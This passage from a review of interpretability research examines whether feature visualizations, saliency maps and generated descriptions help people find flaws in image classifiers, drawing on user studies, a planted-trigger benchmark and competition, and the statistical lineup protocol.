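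Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials. They took a photo that strongly activated a unit, made two copies, and covered a different part of each with a square in that part's average colour. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Each person worked with one of five kinds of reference material:

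- **No reference images:** 60% correct.
- **Synthetic images:** 67%.
- **The most strongly activating photos, a mixture of photos and synthetic images, or photos blurred everywhere except in the most important patch:** between 66% and 67% for each of the three.

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. If people can reach 60% by looking at the photo alone, they have 40 points left to gain, and the synthetic images added seven. The two lead researchers did all the trials themselves to show what motivated experts could achieve, and they too did about equally well with every kind of reference image.

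The earlier advantage of photos disappeared in this task, where both options were copies of the same photo that differed only in the square. This fits the idea that people had partly been matching images by general appearance.

People without reference images did better than chance because they could guess that a unit responds to the main object and choose the copy in which that object was still visible. In a pilot study with 42 people for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) placed the squares in the same way but used output units, which stand for labels such as "hot dog" or "peacock". Participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Without this control group, a score of 83% with visualizations could easily have been mistaken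 for evidence that they work. For the main study, the researchers put the second square on a different object or on another part of the same one.

Their method, MACO, was designed for newer networks, for which the older method often produces unreadable pictures full of fine detail. One can write any image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photos and searches only for the best phases:

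$$x^{*} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r\,e^{i\varphi^{*}}\right)$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the finished picture, $r$ contains the average magnitudes, $\varphi^{*}$ contains the phases that activate the unit most, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ combines the waves into an image. Fine-grained waves are weak in natural photos, so the picture cannot fill up with noise. Unlike methods that use a second model to make pictures look realistic, MACO adds very little from outside the network under study.

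The researchers recruited 191 people and dropped 17 who scored significantly below chance. The other 174 saw pictures from the older method, MACO pictures with or without a mask that hides unimportant areas, or no pictures. Scores were significantly higher with either version of MACO than with the older method or no pictures. Scores with the older method did not differ significantly from scores with no pictures.

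Fel and colleagues report the differences as log-odds. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures, they correspond to about 66% with the older method, 75% with masked MACO pictures and 79% with unmasked ones. This improvement shows that poor results for one visualization method don't mean the whole approach fails. A vision transformer was still harder to understand than the two older networks in the study.

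The result is less encouraging for finding flaws than it looks. All the units stood for familiar labels, so a clear picture of a peacock was enough to make people look for the peacock. They didn't have to notice that a network had learned something unexpected about peacocks. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a picture may have to look unlike a natural photo to reveal a spurious feature, and MACO partly prevents pictures from looking that way.

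### Recognising planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to find a flaw directly. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which makes it give a particular wrong label. The triggers served purely as test material. The researchers chose ones that anyone would recognise, four of each type:

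| Type of trigger | Example | Share of test images with the trigger that get the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photo | A clownfish leads to "albatross" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photo | Elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An ordinary object in the scene | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Half of the pasted pictures and half of the styles were designed to work only on photos of one class, because real failures can also depend on a combination of features.

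The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise or search for images that produce each wrong label. Four were versions of feature visualization, which visualised either the output unit for the label or ten units in the layer before it, with two ways of drawing the image for each. Most of the others looked for a patch that makes the network give the wrong label when pasted into a photo. One of these, SNAFUE, then replaces the synthetic patches with real photos that activate the network similarly, so that people see natural images.

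For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for every trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, which makes 1,000 participants in total. No single method let people identify the trigger more than half the time, and the best reached 49%. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, the share $k$ who did recognise it follows from the accuracy $a$:

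$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{8a-1}{7}$$

For 49%, this gives about 42%.

Accuracy varied widely between triggers. None of the methods helped people identify the four styles, which affect the look of the whole image. If people were merely guessing on those, an overall accuracy of 49% means that they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight triggers. The best methods were therefore fairly useful for flaws that consist of an object.

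Casper and colleagues found no convincing sign that the familiar method of feature visualization, from the Distill article, succeeded, whether they visualized the output unit or units inside the network. Visualizing the output unit with images drawn by a small second network was among the better methods. Visualizing inner units was less effective, probably because several units together represent a trigger and many of the units shown had little to do with it. This is a problem for the approach in the previous experiments, where people study one unit at a time, because even a perfect understanding of a few units may not reveal what the whole model does.

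People were most accurate when they saw the images from all nine methods, but the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant. People also did better on the questions than CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### How the test differs from real debugging

Choosing a trigger from a list is much easier than discovering it. A participant who sees a brownish ring with a pink smear may not recognize it but still pick "donut" because the other seven options fit worse. The engineer has no list, and if she wrote one, it might not include the hospital tag.

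The researchers had also narrowed the search by making images only for labels that had a trigger. A person auditing an ImageNet classifier would have to check all 1,000 labels. Suppose that 12 of them have a trigger, and that the auditor recognises 49% of these but also wrongly suspects 5% of the other labels. She would report about six real triggers and 49 false ones, so only 11% of her reports would be correct. The 5% is an assumption, because the survey showed no images for labels without a trigger and so didn't measure how often people raise false alarms.

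Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers may also be easier to find than real bugs because planting tends to create a very strong association between the trigger and the wrong label. A visualization method searches for whatever raises a label's score most, and a clownfish that makes the network label almost any photo "albatross" must raise that label's score a great deal. Many real cues change the prediction only in doubtful cases. In Two4Two, the artificial task with two kinds of animal, the network did use colour, but changing an animal's colour flipped just 7% of its predictions. A search for the image with the highest score might not show such a cue at all.

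However, a trigger's strength doesn't fully determine whether people can identify it. The style triggers produced the wrong label at least 82% of the time, but nobody could identify them. The fork and the other everyday objects had weaker effects, but the researchers consider them the most realistic triggers, because a network learns to associate forks with cicadas much as it learns to associate forks with food.

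Strength aside, a real cue could even be harder to notice because it looks like it belongs in the picture. A clownfish looks out of place in a picture of an albatross, but water looks normal in a picture for "snorkel", so the viewer may see it and not realise that the network relies on it too much.

### Saliency maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on the pasted pictures, in two networks. To make the conditions ideal, they applied the methods to 100 photos that already contained a trigger, which covered about a twelfth of the photo. They computed each map's correlation with a perfect map that marks only the trigger, and did the same for an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

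Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, which has no information about the flaw. The plain gradient, LIME and a few others were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The rest, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did little or no better.

This agrees with the earlier finding that some saliency maps largely trace edges, but it is only about pixels. A map with a few very bright dots on the clownfish could have a low correlation and still draw a viewer's eye to the right place. The researchers conclude that synthesis methods do more with less data, since they can reveal a trigger that is in none of the user's images. That is a real advantage in principle, but they measured the saliency maps by correlation and the synthesised images by people's choices, so the results don't show which would help a person more.

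### A competition to do better

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on the benchmark. In the first challenge, teams had to beat the 49% with new images or captions for the same 12 triggers, again with 100 people per method and eight options. A team led by Yun set a new record with an image generator trained to produce patches that lead to the wrong label but don't look like that label. The competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks a method that combines synthetic images with captions second, one that uses only words third, and a form of feature visualization last.

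Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed that feature visualization method, think it has difficulties because when a network has learned many real features of a label, the search tends to find those and miss the trigger. For example, a picture for "cicada" will mostly look like a cicada. The teams led by Yun and Moore, which took the first two places, discouraged their images from resembling the label, so other things that produce the label were more likely to appear.

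The second challenge was closer to real discovery. The network contained four more triggers, all everyday objects, and the organisers kept these objects secret. Teams could use any means to guess them and had no list of options:

| Secret trigger | Wrong label | Share of test images with the wrong label | Entries that named the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 |
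| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 |

Two entries, by Yun's team and by Nicolson, named all four. This is probably the best evidence so far that such methods can help someone find an unknown flaw, because a person is very unlikely to guess "carrot" by luck when the answer could be any object. Four of the five entries also found the chair, although it had the weakest effect.

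However, the people who succeeded were specialists using their own tools, and they knew there was something to find. Both perfect entries also compared the flawed network with a sound one trained for the same task, which an engineer usually doesn't have. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a label's score is to many words, then keeps the words for which the flawed network is more sensitive than the sound one. This removes everything that any good network would associate with a drum and leaves the carrot. An engineer with a single arthritis model can't make this comparison, and if she trained a second model on the same X-rays, it would probably rely on the same tag.

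People could identify each pasted picture and everyday object with at least one of the methods from 2023 or the competition, but they could not identify the styles with any of them. Current methods may be unable to depict a style, or people may be unable to recognise one when they see it. The results are not enough to tell which.

### Descriptions in words

Recent methods describe in words what activates a unit and use generated images as illustrations. This could help because viewers have to work out for themselves what most of the pictures discussed so far show.

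*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. It starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a random object" and gives it to an image generator. The classifier scores the resulting image for the label under study. One language model suggests how to change the phrase, based on whether the score has been rising or falling, and another rewrites it. The loop runs for up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, so a single label can take four hours on two powerful processors. At the end, UNBOX lists the words that activated the label most when tested one by one.

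Some of the results look like useful warnings. For "snorkel", the images that activated a ResNet-50 often showed water, waves or sea animals, which matches what crowd workers had found in the sparse model of Wong and colleagues. Carnemolla and colleagues tested such clues more strictly, using a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the spurious cue, as in the study by Enouen and Galhotra. They generated images that the classifier confidently assigned to a label and had another model describe them. The descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Retraining with these descriptions raised accuracy in the worst group of images, such as waterbirds on land, from 62.6% to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% when using the correct group labels. DEXTER, a 2025 method that needs the model's weights, reached 90.5%.

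The descriptions therefore contained information about the spurious cue. But software turned them into group labels for retraining, and no person had to read "water" and decide that something was wrong. *UNBOX* lists human validation among its contributions but describes no experiment with participants.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to units inside a network. A language model proposes a description, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the score. After ten rounds, the method tries a more general summary and returns the best description. For about a quarter of the units, the best description came from the language model rather than from the starting list of ImageNet labels.

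The main evaluation of LINE is automatic. Pictures generated from its descriptions activated the unit more than control pictures did about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the next best method. In some examples the researchers also removed the described object from a photo. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of a "volcano" unit almost to zero.

A second measure gives less encouraging results. It correlates the unit's activation on photos from the whole dataset with a separate model's rating of how well the description fits each photo. LINE came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. The separate model's judgements are imperfect, which lowers the figure. Even so, the contrast between the two measures resembles what Zimmermann and colleagues found with people in 2023. A description can correctly identify what activates a unit most but be little help in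 predicting its response to ordinary images.

The competition tested verbal explanations with people, giving Nicolson's words and the captions from Moore's team to 100 participants each. UNBOX and LINE have so far mainly shown that their words fit the model. That fit is necessary for finding flaws, but it doesn't establish that a reader would find them.

Both also require a flaw that can be described in words. UNBOX had trouble with "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to rely on subtle textures and shapes among dense leaves that are hard to describe. The planted styles might cause the same difficulty. The image generator must also be able to draw what the words describe. Zaigrajew and colleagues say good generators may be lacking for medical images, so for the engineer's knee X-rays, the loop might never produce a convincing picture of a hospital tag to show her model.

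## Predicting a model's answers and judging whether they are right

Most studies that test visual explanations on people don't plant a flaw in the model. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found only 16 in which the researchers had manipulated the model or its data. Many of the others asked participants to predict an ordinary model's answer for a new image, or to judge whether an answer it had given was right.

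Both tasks are convenient because researchers can use a standard network as it is, whereas planting a flaw requires extra training and a check that the model really uses the cue. Researchers also know the correct response to every question. Each participant can answer dozens of questions, so researchers can measure the effect of an explanation more precisely than if each participant gave a single verdict on whether to release a model.

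But people can do well at either task without finding a flaw. In the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants could predict the answer "wolf" without judging whether the rule behind it was bad. Judging whether answers are right is even less like finding flaws. Suppose the engineer's arthritis model is right about 97 of 100 knee X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data. If she accepts those 97 answers and rejects the other three, she gets a perfect score whether or not she has noticed the hospital tag. She may well attribute the three errors to blurry images. If she notices the tag and rejects correct answers because the model got them from it, her score falls.

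### Predicting what a network will answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, participants could study 12 similar training photos with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the training photos, but not for the photo whose result they were predicting. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

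Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, which is less than one extra correct prediction in 14. The difference is about half a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.045). The maps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants (η² = 0.063). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference.

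The maps had a much larger effect on what people wrote about the network. Participants listed features they thought it was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were features a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps (η² = 0.295). The rest were general properties such as colour, image quality or background. These percentages don't show whether people were right about the network. For horses, people with maps mentioned the background and colour less often, which would be a disadvantage if the network relied on either.

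Participants also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right about only six of the 14 photos. They predicted the outcome correctly 79.4% of the time when the network was right, but only 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. For the group with maps, the last two figures seem to be 49.2% and 43.8%. If so, nearly all of the benefit came from photos that the network got wrong, and most of it from missed animals, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 44%. That would be encouraging for debugging, although 44% is still worse than tossing a coin. Alqaraawi and colleagues also warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome.

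In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photos from one ImageNet class with their saliency maps. They estimated how often the network classified photos of that class correctly, then predicted which of six other photos it would get right.

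| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, and better than Guided Backpropagation on the first. The gap between Grad-CAM and LIME in the accuracy estimates was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the reported confidence intervals. In the predictions, it was about two photos out of 72. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the display, because only the Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible copy of the photo.

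Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the maps helped. An error rate of 37% is also unimpressive. Networks of the type they used classify roughly three quarters of ImageNet photos correctly. If the photos in the study were typical, someone who ignored the maps and judged every classification correct would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

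### More accurate maps and better predictions

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps automatically. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of seven measures, even though people did better with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation tests in 2018. On some measures, better scores went with worse human performance. One common measure adds pixels back to a blurred image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records how quickly the network's score recovers. The better LIME's maps did on this measure, the worse people's accuracy estimates were.

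Colin and colleagues also found that the most accurate maps were not the most useful. But maps from different methods differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by constructing the maps themselves. They used line graphs instead of photos so that their 200 participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. Each graph was a randomly wavering line of 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added to a stretch of 30 points at a random position. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the one that determined the class.

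For one group, the heatmap was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the correct stretch of the graph by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everything else about the heatmaps stayed the same. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback. They then predicted a simulated AI's answers for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and described the rule they thought the AI followed.

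| Overlap | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Prediction accuracy clearly dropped when heatmap overlap fell from 100% to 70%, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. At 70%, accuracy was already close to guessing, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of ten points or more below that level. With full overlap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others were close to guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

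This matters for automatic faithfulness scores, which estimate how well an explanation reflects what drives the model. An increase in overlap from 55% to 70% made little or no difference to people, although it would look like real progress on a benchmark and researchers who develop explanation methods often treat a higher score as an improvement for users. Even when the heatmaps had a perfect score, more than half of the participants stayed below 80%, although the AI followed one simple rule. The scores may be more useful for rejecting bad methods than for ranking good ones, since hardly anyone succeeded with the two least accurate heatmaps.

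The exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to photos. Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a known region, whereas most faithfulness scores measure how the output changes when pixels are removed, and the two measures can give different results. Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shifted heatmap is worse than none.

The written answers suggest that people who can predict a model's answers can't always find its flaws. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly with full overlap, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Putting a pattern in a line graph into words is hard, so some of them may have understood more than they could express. But an engineer has to know that the model uses the tag before she can decide that it shouldn't. People also judged their own understanding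 poorly. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, whose predictions were barely better than chance, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In the other common task, participants already know the network's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photos with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Half the participants saw ordinary ImageNet photos and half saw photos of dog breeds.

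One group saw only the label and the confidence. Two groups also saw a saliency map, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object in the photo, which a separate program drew without using the network. The last group saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. A third of the test photos had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and a third were adversarial, meaning someone had altered the pixels very slightly to make the network fail.

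| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown training photos did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object map. The saliency maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong, so people had little reason to change their minds. Training photos let people compare the image with examples of the predicted label. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", for example, participants could see that the lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

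When the images were of dog breeds, training photos and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging whether the network's label was right. A layperson who sees a Gordon setter next to three training photos of Bernese mountain dogs may not notice the difference, so the wrong label looks well supported. Nguyen and colleagues found that on adversarial dog photos, both kinds of explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes.

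These figures depend heavily on the mix of photos, since the network was wrong about two thirds of them. The researchers therefore also estimated the results for photos with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts the label if the confidence is high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached about 87% to 89%. Heatmaps therefore helped under realistic conditions, but this range includes the map of the main object, which contains no information about the network. At least some of the benefit must come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from showing how the network reached its answer.

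For ordinary dog photos, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, while people shown training photos did slightly better, at 82.9%. Training photos were the best aid for this mixture of dog photos, although they were among the worst for another.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. Those shown training photos averaged 76.7% and those shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but groups of six and five are too small for a firm comparison. For an engineer, similar training images are mainly useful for checking whether a label fits.

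*HIVE* (2021) describes a larger set of experiments, with nearly 1,000 participants, on Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to explain themselves: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The explanations led people to trust the classifiers' predictions even when these were wrong, and people could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In another task, participants saw four candidate labels with a Grad-CAM map for each, and identified the network's choice more often than chance. Müller points out that the researchers had replaced the label names with "class 1", "class 2" and so on, so participants had only the maps to go on. Beating chance under these conditions is weak evidence that maps add anything to the information people normally have.

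*HIVE* may underrate ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the two classifiers that match parts of an image to learned patches, or prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the display didn't show how strongly each prototype had responded. Someone who can't see which comparisons counted most will find it harder to spot a bad decision. These objections don't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

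### Clinicians with imperfect advice

Laypeople who can't recognise a dog breed are unlikely to notice that an explanation makes no sense, so professionals might do better. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each of them judged 80 X-rays for which an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. They saw only the suggestion for 20 X-rays, the suggestion and a Grad-CAM map for another 20, the suggestion and a short written explanation for another 20, and all three for the last 20. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

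Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. This average hides effects in opposite directions:

- **When the advice was wrong**, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.
- **When the advice was wrong but the explanation contained mostly correct information**, people with a written explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people without any explanation.
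- **When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice**, people with both kinds of explanation did best, 4.5 points ahead of those with only a map.
- **When the quality did not match**, people with a map were 4.9 points less accurate than people without any explanation.

The participants' preferences were no guide to any of this. They liked written explanations best and ranked maps last, slightly behind having no explanation.

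The last result in the list doesn't necessarily mean that saliency maps are bad for finding flaws. One kind of mismatch is correct advice with a poor explanation, which a model that relies on a hospital tag produces when it gives the right diagnosis and the map highlights the tag. A clinician who becomes suspicious and rejects that diagnosis loses accuracy in this experiment, but an engineer looking for flaws should be suspicious too. Lower accuracy in this situation may therefore partly show that people can read the maps. Kayser and colleagues did not plant a systematic flaw, so their data can't show whether such suspicion would have helped anyone find one.

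Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, on 12 chest X-rays each. The AI was right about two thirds of the images.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
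| AI diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The AI's diagnosis helped physicians a great deal when it was right, and adding the map made almost no difference. With standard errors of 6 to 7 points, the study could not have detected a small effect of the map. The first row shows that physicians without AI also did badly on the images that the AI got wrong, probably because those images were difficult. Without that comparison, the 25% for saliency maps might have looked like the result of over-reliance on the AI.

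A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. SmoothGrad maps raised this to 88.5%, but the improvement was not significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so even this small gain might come from practice. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

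### A clear benefit in two workplaces

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest positive results. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score, and half the workers also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion, again with or without heatmaps.

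The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. The table shows the two components separately, with false alarm rates calculated from the reported figures. Hits and false alarms here refer to judgments about circuit boards and lungs, not about models.

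| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |
| The factory AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Radiologists, score only | 90.4% | 32.2% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 90.4% | 22.8% |
| The X-ray AI alone | 71.4% | 7.0% |

The factory workers improved on both measures, and 73.1% of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, but raised fewer false alarms with them.

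When the AI was wrong, factory workers with heatmaps overruled it more often than those without (96.9% against 86.4% of errors), but radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often (50.8% against 57.7%). Radiologists with heatmaps also followed correct advice more often (82.1% against 72.4%), so the heatmaps seem to have made them generally more willing to accept the AI's advice. This would be risky with a flawed model. The chest X-ray study without viewers had found that highlighting in the right part of the body is a poor indicator of whether an answer is correct.

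These figures for the AI's errors come from very few images. Its hit and false alarm rates imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. One X-ray with an unusually persuasive heatmap could have produced much of the difference among the radiologists.

### Why the results differ

Müller's review confirms that mixed results are common. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm in at least one comparison. The counts overlap because many studies reported several outcomes. The review did not exclude small or weak studies, and only about half of its 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance, so these counts are better evidence of how much results vary than of how large the effect is.

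How often the AI is right explains part of the variety. If people only have to accept or reject an answer, their accuracy is

$$A = q\,f + (1 - q)\,o$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that are right, $f$ is the share of right answers that people follow, and $o$ is the share of wrong answers that they overrule. Heatmaps raised $f$ by 9.7 points for the radiologists and lowered $o$ by 6.9 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, as theirs was, this improves accuracy by about 8 points. If the AI were right 70% of the time, as in the study by Kayser and colleagues, the same change in behaviour would be worth 4.7 points. With the mixture that Nguyen and colleagues used, where only a third of the labels were right, it would cost 1.4 points. People would probably behave differently with a much worse AI, but the calculation shows that an explanation which mainly increases agreement can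 look helpful or harmful depending on which images the researchers choose.

It also matters whether viewers can check what the map highlights. The factory heatmaps marked places where a circuit board deviated from a faultless one, and the workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A missing component is easy to see once a worker looks at the right spot. Untrained online workers also improved by 6.3 points on this task, so it apparently didn't take much expertise. A heatmap on a dog's head doesn't help someone who can't tell the two breeds apart by their heads. Müller similarly argues that saliency maps help when the question is where something is.

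A factory heatmap therefore shows where a defect might be more than it explains how the AI works. Senoner and colleagues did not test a group given heatmaps drawn independently of the AI, like the object maps in the ImageNet study. Such a group might have improved just as much if its heatmaps marked the defects.

Müller also separates tasks about the image, such as finding a lesion, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answers. Maps usually helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right, but they helped with tasks about the AI more often when it was wrong. The radiologists fit the first pattern and the participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study probably fit the second, though the factory workers benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. So results from a diagnostic task are only weak evidence of whether the same maps would help someone find a flaw.

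Among tasks about the AI, Müller found the most consistent benefits for detecting biases. This is encouraging, but Müller's evidence includes the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the two release studies by Adebayo and colleagues and the prediction study by Colin and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for those studies. It also has the same gaps, such as the lack of sound models in the husky experiment.

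Participants' experience with flawed models may also matter. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over an AI without them. Its participants had also seen explanations from a systematically biased AI, which Senoner and colleagues suspect made them trust the AI less. If so, they may have become warier of all the AI's advice without recognising the bias. Diagnostic accuracy alone can't show whether they recognised it.

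## The lineup protocol in statistical graphics

When a saliency map highlights a hospital tag, a viewer can't tell whether that is unusual unless they know what maps for unflawed models look like. Statisticians have a similar problem with ordinary graphs. A scatterplot may seem to show a trend or a cluster, but many scatterplots of random numbers seem to show one too.

*Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates this with nine histograms showing how accurately 500 simulated people performed nine tasks. Every level of accuracy was equally likely in every task. Even so, accuracy in one histogram seems to peak around 70% and then drop off, and in another very few people score between 20% and 30%. It is easy to think of reasons for these patterns, although they are due to chance. Most people expect random data to look much flatter than it does. In a histogram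 of this kind with ten bars, each bar represents 50 people on average, but the tallest typically represents about 61 and the shortest about 39.

Students are often surprised by how much clustering appears in randomly coloured maps, according to *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024). In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) mention a published analysis in which researchers made a similar mistake, reading too much into the gaps between groups in a plot of gene data although the groups did not differ in gene expression.

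### Hiding the real plot among decoys

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a test for such patterns and named it the lineup, after the police procedure in which a witness has to pick out the suspect from a row of innocent people. One of their examples asks whether US cities with a milder climate have more expensive housing. The test has four steps:

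1. The researcher states a null hypothesis, which describes the world if there is nothing to find. Here it is that housing costs are unrelated to climate.
2. A computer generates 19 datasets that fit this hypothesis. In the example, it shuffles the housing costs among the cities, which keeps all the values but breaks any link with climate.
3. The computer draws all 20 plots in the same style and puts the real one in a random position among the 19 null plots.
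4. Someone who has never seen the real plot picks the one that differs most from the others, and ideally explains the choice.

If housing costs are unrelated to climate, the real plot is one more random arrangement, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05. More null plots would allow a smaller p-value, but people get tired of comparing them. As in other statistical tests, a wrong pick does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

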